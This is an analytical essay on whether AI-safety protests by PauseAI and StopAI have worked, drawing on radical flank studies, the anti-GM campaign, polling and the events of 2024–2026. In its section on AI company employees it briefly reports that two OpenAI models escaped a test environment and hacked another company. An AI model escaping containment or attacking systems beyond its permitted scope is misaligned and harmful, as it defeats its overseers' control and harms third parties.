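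A disruptive group may lead people to think better of its more moderate allies, even if they dislike the group itself. Sociologists call this a positive *radical flank effect*, and a negative one when the group makes people think worse of the moderates.

The best experimental evidence that radical groups can help moderate ones comes from *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which reports two online experiments with 2,772 people about animal rights and climate change. People supported a moderate faction more when the movement also had a radical one, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical tactics produced this effect, but radical demands did not. If this applies to AI, StopAI's blockades could make PauseAI look more reasonable, but StopAI's demand for a permanent ban would not.

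Ostarek and colleagues tested the same idea on a real campaign in their study of Just Stop Oil, published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Social Change Lab and the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November 2022, three days before the M25 blockade began, and surveyed 1,415 of them again after it ended.

Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. Social Change Lab also reports that support for the organisation itself rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004), and both links were statistically significant.

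The Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive protest groups, presents the whole increase in support for Friends of the Earth, equivalent to 2.02 million people, as evidence of the radical flank effect in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The data support a much smaller claim. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.09 points in support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures are in the original scale points, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support. The blockade may have influenced people who did not report greater awareness, but other causes could easily explain the rest.

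The COP27 climate summit is one possible explanation, because it took place during the same two weeks. Social Change Lab thinks it was the main reason that support for climate policies rose, and points out that awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked only to support for Friends of the Earth. However, people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the blockade, and those who followed the news more closely that fortnight may have learned about both groups. The survey also asked about both, which may have made the contrast between them unusually obvious.

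### Why do the findings conflict?

Researchers have measured support for three different things, which can move in different directions.

| Study | The disruptive group | More moderate groups | The policy or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, United States | Lower | | Often lower |
| Simpson and colleagues, online | | Higher | |
| Social Change Lab, Britain | | Higher | No clear link |
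| Nylund and colleagues, Australia and Britain | Lower | No loss found | No loss found |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, France | Lower | No gain found | Lower |
| Vandeweerdt, Britain | | | Higher |

Support for the disruptive group falls whenever researchers measure it. The results for policy are the most contradictory. Social Change Lab found a slight negative link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies, which could be chance (p = 0.19). It also found signs of polarisation. As awareness of Just Stop Oil rose, support for climate policies tended to rise among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and fall among those who did not. The average effect can be close to zero, and it depends on the size of each group in a country.

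An earlier Just Stop Oil campaign, which blockaded oil depots in April 2022, did less harm. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss of support for climate policy* bases its conclusion on three surveys of about 2,000 people each. Social Change Lab suspects that the blockades caused less backlash than the M25 protest because they inconvenienced oil companies more than the public. A reader suggested that a backlash might have appeared only after the surveys ended.

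The American and French experiments contradict each other on moderate groups. The French sample was almost three times as large, so it was probably large enough to detect an effect the size of the American one. The French participants may have seen the climate movement as a single group and blamed all of it for what the radicals did. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### What could PauseAI and StopAI each claim?

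PauseAI can point to the Tea Party study, the other weather studies and the French experiment. The French finding that fewer people wanted to join the movement matters especially to a group that hopes to grow. Dickens reached a similar view in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). He was "pretty confident" that peaceful demonstrations help, but less confident about small ones. He thought StopAI was morally justified in blockading AI companies, but he disliked the tactic because the evidence on disruptive protest was ambiguous. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, though he suggested that its letter-writing campaigns might be its most valuable work.

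StopAI can point out that the weather studies describe a kind of protest PauseAI can't yet hold. Just Stop Oil reached nearly the whole country with a few people on gantries, and news articles about such protests may raise support for policies. StopAI might also say that it has chosen a better target, since blocking an AI company's door bothers far fewer people than blocking a motorway. This should reduce both the backlash and the attention, especially when the offices are closed for the weekend, as they were during StopAI's most famous blockade.

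If the radical flank effect is real, it benefits PauseAI more than StopAI, whose members would be the ones going to jail. It also depends on people telling the groups apart. Friends of the Earth was well known and had its own history, while few people had heard of either PauseAI or StopAI, and reporters often described them together. PauseAI would therefore be right to distance itself from StopAI whether the effect is positive or negative.

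Research on how protest affects policy matters most for both groups, because neither a treaty nor a ban requires the public to like PauseAI. That evidence is too contradictory to favour blockades or to rule them out.

### What about AI?

The closest thing to an experiment on AI protests is a survey that tested messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that among 1,063 respondents, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. This supports PauseAI US's broad recruiting and StopAI's recent turn away from "all doom". But a survey can't show that these people would attend a protest, or that those worried about their jobs would want the pause PauseAI is asking for.

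Warnings about extinction may still change opinions. Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, cites an experiment by the Existential Risk Observatory in which media coverage of the danger increased support for a pause. But a message can persuade people without making them angry enough to march. In *Go Mobilize* (2023), Harrison advises protesters to talk less about percentages and more about injustice, such as a few chief executives deciding to build AGI on everyone's behalf.

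### Did protesters stop genetically modified crops?

Harrison mainly studies the campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, which he considers a useful precedent for a pause on AI. Like AI, GM crops were a new and profitable technology with powerful companies behind them, and they had caused no obvious disaster. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature and surveyed six historians.

European opposition to genetic modification (GM) rose sharply between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. In 1997 several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Under pressure from campaigners, supermarkets began removing GM ingredients in March 1998. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which created a moratorium in practice. Harrison writes that by 2018 European farmers were growing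 less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The protests against GM crops were small, and Harrison found none in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people. Activists in superhero costumes made the news by occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto. Activists also blocked ships carrying GM crops without much backlash. Harrison thinks that blocking the entrance to an AI laboratory might work the same way, but he worries that it could alienate sympathetic researchers inside.

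Activists also destroyed test fields, often secretly, to make research more expensive. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000, and European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Part of that fall must have come from the moratorium, since companies had less reason to test crops they could not sell. Harrison advises against similar sabotage of AI chips, partly because governments would punish it harshly.

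The comparison breaks down in several places:

- **Allies in power.** Green parties were in government in several European countries. Harrison sees the lack of such allies as the biggest obstacle to a pause. In a survey of 120 experts on protest, 67% said that having a sympathetic government was at least quite important.
- **Shops.** A supermarket could drop GM food and sell something else at little cost. AI companies were willing to lose money for years, so Harrison doubts that boycotts could stop them.
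- **Benefits.** GM food offered shoppers very little, while many people use AI every day. A pause on new models would let them keep the current ones, but StopAI would take those away too.
- **Lobbying.** Harrison thought the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s was stronger than the AI lobby of 2023. He expected this to change quickly, and he was writing when OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, a small fraction of its value now.

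The most serious problem with the comparison is that the GM campaign stopped the technology only in Europe. American companies such as Monsanto kept developing it, and American farmers planted it widely. Europeans could still mostly avoid GM food, but a regional ban on AI would not protect anyone from a system that escapes human control elsewhere. The leading AI companies are also American, so the protesters need to succeed in the United States, where the GM campaign failed.

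Harrison replies that the United States could pause AI development on its own for a while because it controls so much of the chip supply. He also notes that American regulators were more cautious than European ones from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, so national attitudes can change. Both points are reasonable, but they show only that an American pause is possible, not that protests would bring it about.

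It is also difficult to know how much the protesters contributed in Europe. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison's companion study of other technologies that governments restrained, estimates how much protests raised the probability of each outcome. For Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, the estimate is only 5 to 15 percentage points. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and Harrison chose the GM case knowing that the campaign had succeeded.

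A commenter objected that nearly everyone with technical knowledge of GM crops considers Europe's restrictions a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had overregulated the crops, though he finds the concerns about AI more credible. If the commenter is right, the campaign against GM crops shows that protesters can stop a useful technology for bad reasons, which will worry anyone who thinks PauseAI is trying to do the same.

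Luck and timing also played a large part. Activists had questioned the safety of GM crops since the 1980s, when most Europeans hardly knew the technology existed. Opinion began to move in 1996, when the mad cow disease crisis coincided with the first shipments of GM crops. The cloning of Dolly the sheep became news the following February. Mad cow disease and Dolly made people much more suspicious of scientists and food companies, though neither had anything to do with whether GM food was safe. Activists already had organisations ready to take advantage of that suspicion.

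## What did the small protests achieve while few people were paying attention?

PauseAI's 2024 protests won none of their main demands. OpenAI kept working for the military, and the Seoul summit ended without a pause or a treaty. No one in government or at an AI company seems to have said that year that the protesters had changed their mind. The protests may have helped PauseAI build the organisation behind its later, larger demonstrations, but by 2026 many people were angry about AI for reasons that had little to do with PauseAI.

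### Most people agreed, but few had it on their minds

StopAI cites 63% support for preventing superintelligent AI. That figure comes from an online YouGov poll of 1,118 voters, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that, in the same survey, 73% thought AI companies should be liable for harm their technology causes and 64% wanted a government organisation to audit AI.

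The institute campaigns for slowing AI down, so its choice of questions calls for some caution. But other surveys had similar results. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast and only 2.5% thought it too slow. AI Impacts, a research group, reviewed about 28 surveys in *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* and concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. That view is closer to PauseAI's than to that of StopAI, which wants to shut down most of the AI people already use.

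Figures from 2024 are scarcer. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found widespread support for slowing and regulating advanced AI, but its data are from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters who answered the same question in July 2023. Students at one university are not representative of the country, so the gap does not show that support fell.

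Salience is easier to measure for 2024 because the polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list to choose from. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024) has a category for the advancement of computers and technology, which would include AI. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the share of people who gave an answer in that category was never above 1%. Gallup's May interviews ran from the 1st to the 23rd, a period that included both PauseAI's international protest and the Seoul summit, and fewer than 0.5% of people named technology. In June nobody in a sample of 1,005 did, while 22% named immigration. Gallup may have counted a few people who were worried about losing work to AI under unemployment, but only 2% named unemployment at all.

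Many people could have been worried despite such a low figure. If 0.3% of American adults had considered technology the country's biggest problem, a random sample of that size would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. That share would be almost 800,000 people. If they existed and PauseAI had known how to find them, it could have held very large protests with a small fraction of them.

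Surveys that mention AI by name get higher numbers, but AI still ranked well behind other issues. The Benton Institute's *AI Regulation is Not a Priority for Americans* describes a November 2023 poll by Axios and Morning Consult in which 69% of adults were concerned about AI's development, but only 27% called regulating it a top priority, which placed it 11th of 15 issues. Some may have thought regulation was hopeless. In Axios' *Poll* (2023), 44% of women and 23% of men said it wasn't possible to regulate AI.

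Remmelt Ellen was describing this gap when he called answering a poll "low-commitment". To close it, he wanted StopAI to tell the public more stories about how recklessly AI companies were behaving. The AI Policy Institute also acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues, and thought this was because the technology's effects had been only moderate so far.

A member of Congress who opposed restrictions on AI in 2024 would have disagreed with most voters, but almost none of those voters considered AI the country's main problem. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect how people vote, so PauseAI needed to make people who already agreed with it care more, rather than convert a hostile public.

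### Whom can 20 protesters reach?

A protest can only affect people who hear about it. Its effect on the whole country is therefore

change in national opinion = share of people who hear of the protest × average effect on those who hear

Suppose that 20 people protest outside a ministry in a country with 50 million adults, that 1,000 passers-by notice them, and that the protesters are very persuasive and win over 5% of those passers-by. All these numbers are invented.

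| How people hear of the protest | People who hear | Share of adults | Effect on those who hear | Change in national opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They walk past it | 1,000 | 0.002% | +5 points | +0.0001 points |
| They read one article | 200,000 | 0.4% | +2 points | +0.008 points |
| It is in the national news for a week | 20 million | 40% | +2 points | +0.8 points |
| It is in the news because of a threat | 20 million | 40% | −2 points | −0.8 points |

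The passers-by add 50 supporters, raising national support by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, which is 30,000 times larger. Better slogans would hardly help, because even if every passer-by changed their mind, national opinion would move by only 0.002 points. Moving it by one point at the original rate would take 10,000 such protests, each with new passers-by.

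The same calculation applies to salience. In the British experiment, reading a news article about an environmental protest raised the share of people who named the environment as a top problem by about 13 points. If an article about PauseAI had done as much for AI, the effect had lasted, and 1% of the country had read it, the national figure would have risen by 0.13 points, too little to show up in Gallup's rounded numbers.

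The last row shows why a threat can do so much damage. When the audience is large, bad news about a group has as much effect as good news, and StopAI got its widest coverage when Kirchner disappeared. The equation leaves out that people talk to their friends and forget what they read, but neither would give a protest of 20 people national influence.

A small group can achieve more by influencing people who have far more influence than an ordinary voter. Reporters can bring it a larger audience, though each PauseAI protest in 2024 got a handful of articles. Officials can change the rules, and employees can refuse to build something or argue against it from inside. New recruits can organise the next protest. That is why Meindertsma aimed at the 22 people in the room in Seoul, where persuading one person would have achieved more than persuading every passer-by in London.

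### Did the governments in Seoul listen?

PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit* proposes an unusual agenda for the treaty summit the group wanted. Attendees would first spend a few days learning how neural networks work and why AI is hard to control, then negotiate a pause. The proposal was modeled on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lasting pollutants.

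The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024 with an online session for government leaders, and digital ministers met the next day. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link their AI safety institutes in a network, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an account by the Washington think tank CSIS. Japan, South Korea and Canada also announced that they would set up institutes. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to publish safety policies, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies would set those thresholds themselves, and nobody could force them to keep the promise.

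That promise slightly resembles PauseAI's demand, because a company that kept it might have to stop. But PauseAI wanted governments to make that decision and the pause to start immediately. There is no sign that the protesters influenced even this weaker promise. They demonstrated eight days before the summit, when diplomats would normally have settled most of the text.

The summits were moving away from PauseAI's concerns. The hosts in Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and CSIS reports that French officials planned to make safety only one of five topics at the next summit. China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, as it had been at Bletchley Park. In November, protesters asked the safety institutes to come back with a treaty, but they did not get one.

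PauseAI has a better claim to have influenced the first summit. It says on its page that the British government announced the Bletchley meeting "just 5 weeks" after the first PauseAI protest, which had called for such a meeting. The announcement came on 7 June 2023, only 15 days after the protest in Brussels, unless PauseAI is counting an earlier protest missing from its own list.

But in those 15 days the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out. Either of these much more prominent events is a far more likely cause than a handful of people protesting outside a Microsoft office in another country. A government would also need more than two weeks to develop the idea of an international summit.

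American officials may not have needed much persuading that AI should be regulated. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that most local officials already supported oversight of AI in surveys from 2022 and 2023. Like the public, they seem to have agreed in principle without treating the issue as urgent.

PauseAI's clearest success with politicians came later and grew out of the promises made in Seoul. In June 2025 it protested at Google DeepMind, accusing Google of releasing a model without the safety information it had promised. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI's British chapter making the same accusation. The Seoul commitments gave PauseAI a specific complaint that politicians could support without supporting a pause. The letter didn't oblige Google to do anything, and the volunteers who contacted parliamentarians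 probably deserve more of the credit than the protesters.

### OpenAI's military work in 2024 and 2026

There is no evidence that OpenAI considered dropping its military clients after the February 2024 protest.

Two years later, OpenAI did make a concession on military work. It had just announced a deal to supply AI to the US military, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Futurism's *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* reports that people uninstalled the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the usual rate, while Anthropic's rival app, Claude, rose to the top of the app store. Nearly 1,000 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter against the use of their technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "rushed" the agreement, and within days he said the company was changing it to prohibit the surveillance of US citizens, but he did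 not promise to keep the technology out of autonomous weapons.

About 50 people from the group QuitGPT protested at OpenAI's headquarters on Tuesday of that week, perhaps as many as in February 2024. Altman had announced the change by Monday, so their protest cannot have caused it. The march in London was on the Saturday before, but OpenAI had more obvious reasons to worry about its customers and staff.

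The comparison suggests that OpenAI responds to pressure when it could lose something, though there are only two cases and the 2026 contract was much more controversial. It also makes the protesters' choice of target in 2024 look reasonable, since Elmore and Kirchner had picked an issue on which OpenAI would eventually make concessions, though few of its users were thinking about it yet.

### Did the protests persuade AI companies' staff?

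Protesters outside OpenAI in 2024 urged its employees to quit. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's research on controlling superintelligent AI, announced their departures within two days of the May protest. Neither mentioned the protesters, and Leike said he left after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies publicly called for something close to what PauseAI wanted. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. More signed over the following days. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*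 that the signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary.

The employees wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and PauseAI's Meindertsma had said much the same in Brussels three years earlier. But the idea was not unique to PauseAI. The open letter of March 2023 had already described AI laboratories as being in a race, and anyone who works for one of the competing companies can see the problem without a protester pointing it out.

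No source seems to connect the employees' letter to the protests. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) linked the letter to rapid advances in AI and to OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) also mentioned the hack, and calls by Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an international watchdog. The signatories who gave reasons mostly described what they had seen at work. One said the speed of progress had surprised them every few months for years, and another cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real security holes.

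The protests may still have had some influence. People rarely name a demonstration as the reason they changed their mind, and an engineer who first thought about extinction after reading a protester's sign in 2024 might not mention the sign or even remember it. But the explanation the employees gave is enough to account for the letter, which would probably have appeared even if PauseAI had never existed.

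The protests might have made the letter's wording more cautious. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi praised the letter's drafters for distinguishing "pacing" from older terms such as "pause" and "shutdown", and stressed that the letter asks for preparation, not for a slowdown now. The drafters may simply have meant something different from a pause. But if they avoided the word because it reminded people of protesters, PauseAI had made its own demand harder for insiders to repeat. Nobody has published evidence for either explanation.

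The training pause at OpenAI that July has an even clearer cause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the hack forced the company to pause training and was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt. OpenAI decided on its own to pause after a dangerous incident, whereas PauseAI had asked for every company to halt under government supervision before one happened.

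### Did the early protests make the later ones possible?

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British chapter, told Transformer at the London march in early 2026 that a "tiny protest eight months ago" had led to this one, and that this one would seem tiny compared with the next. He meant the 2025 protest at Google DeepMind, but he could have said the same about the 2024 protest at the ministry.

Many of the people who organised the early protests were still organising in 2026. By then they had rules for protesters, experience with the police, a list of supporters to invite and contacts in other groups, none of which they had in early 2023.

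The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. Even if all 20 people who protested at the ministry in 2024 came back for the 2026 march, they made up only about 13% of PauseAI's contingent of roughly 150. To account for the rest, each would have had to recruit six or seven people over 21 months, or about one every three months. Committed volunteers could plausibly do that, so the early protesters could have been responsible for the whole increase. To find out, PauseAI would have to ask its current members how they first heard of it, and it doesn't seem to have published any such survey.

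There is some evidence that small protests can keep attendees coming back. In the forum discussion *You should come to the AI protest*, someone who had been to several PauseAI protests in Britain wrote that they had been reluctant to go but were glad they did. But people who went once and disliked it are less likely to write about it.

The same discussion's reading list includes LaGina Gause's book *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, which argues that legislators respond more to protest by people for whom protesting is hard. Twenty people who miss work on a Monday to protest may therefore show an official how strongly they feel, though not that many others feel the same way. Zeynep Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas* argues that social media lets groups assemble a huge march before they have learned to make decisions together, so a big crowd may be weaker than it looks. On this view, PauseAI's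 years of small protests were useful training. Marco Giugni's collection *How Social Movements Matter* is also on the list because it shows how hard it is to prove that a movement caused the results credited to it.

### Or did events bring people out?

The rival explanation is that people would have protested in 2026 whatever PauseAI had done in 2024, because AI had begun to affect them. By 2026, according to a Quinnipiac University poll quoted by Slashdot, 70% of American adults believed that AI would lead to job losses, and 55% thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In Britain, about seven in ten people worried about the economic effects of losing jobs to AI, and 57% expected it to cause mass unemployment, according to a King's College London study that the Indian news outlet Aaj Tak summarised in *ChatGPT मेकर OpenAI के दफ्तर में घुसे प्रदर्शनकारी, 13 गिरफ्तार*.

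The mixed concerns of the London marchers fit this explanation well. Transformer reported that Global Action Plan, an environmental group that supported the march, coordinated several demonstrations against data centres that weekend. One marcher, who came with two other picture-book authors and illustrators, had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Most of the marchers its reporter asked had not been following the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, though it had dominated the news that week. PauseAI was reaching people who didn't usually follow AI policy.

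The rapid growth of new groups is stronger evidence that the 2024 protests were not the main reason for the later growth. If they had been, groups without that history should have struggled. Yet Pull the Plug had existed for only a few months when it brought roughly half of the London marchers, matching what PauseAI had built up in almost three years. QuitGPT, which had not protested in 2024 either, drew 50 people to OpenAI's headquarters within days of the Pentagon deal. However, Pull the Plug could draw on one founder's experience in Extinction Rebellion.

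StopAI is evidence in the other direction. Gazetteer SF reported in the summer of 2026 that the group had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco despite growing public anger over data centres. Only about 20 people came to its press conference after Kaufmyn's sentencing, although it had been protesting since 2024 and had just been in the national news. Even when people are angry, they need a group they have heard of, trust and can easily join, and the Kirchner affair had made StopAI harder to trust.

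AI incidents seem to have helped PauseAI recruit, judging by the jumps in its volunteer sign-ups in 2026. PauseAI already had a website, local groups and volunteers to welcome newcomers, the kind of network Elmore had wanted in place before a frightening event. That network is probably the best evidence that the early protests achieved something, though PauseAI might have built it with meetings and online recruiting alone.

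Concerns about jobs, data centres and AI incidents probably explain most of the increase in people willing to protest, and PauseAI's earlier work helps explain why some of them protested with PauseAI. The evidence isn't good enough to estimate each factor's share more precisely.

Public attention had also changed less than it might seem. In the spring and summer of 2026, still only 1% or less of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Yet polling by Blue Rose Research, reported in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, showed that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. The two results may be compatible. In June 2024 only 3% of Gallup's respondents named abortion, 2% the environment and 1% guns, so an issue can overtake all three and still be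 the main concern of very few people.

### The occupation in Washington, August 2026

On 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington, a few blocks from the White House. Two hours later, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, Wilkins reported. That was more than four times the number arrested at StopAI's best-known blockade.

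The organisers of the occupation were QuitGPT and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, not PauseAI or StopAI. The students had just attended a training session run by the organisers and the Young Democratic Socialists of America. Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026) describes signs that read "OpenAI Bought My Senator" and an organiser's worries about jobs after college, clean drinking water and technology companies' money in elections. A political committee that supports the AI industry was expected to spend $200 million on that year's midterm elections. The occupation was one of many protests across more than 20 states calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". None of the reported demands was for a pause, and nobody quoted in either article mentioned extinction.

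StopAI may have shown the students that an OpenAI office was a possible target, but nobody involved seems to have said so. Sunrise members had been occupying politicians' offices since 2018, so they did not need to learn the tactic from StopAI. The arrests are therefore better evidence that civil disobedience spread to AI from the climate movement than that StopAI's blockades inspired imitators.

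Four days later, another protest came closer to PauseAI's main concern. Demonstrators from a national campaign against AI expansion walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, wearing hot pink vests that identified them as AI agents. They carried balloons and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). It was a joke about the previous month's hack. The Bellevue protesters could refer to a recent incident, whereas Shapira was describing something that had not happened yet when he told KQED in May 2024 that nobody knew how to control the systems AI companies were trying to build.
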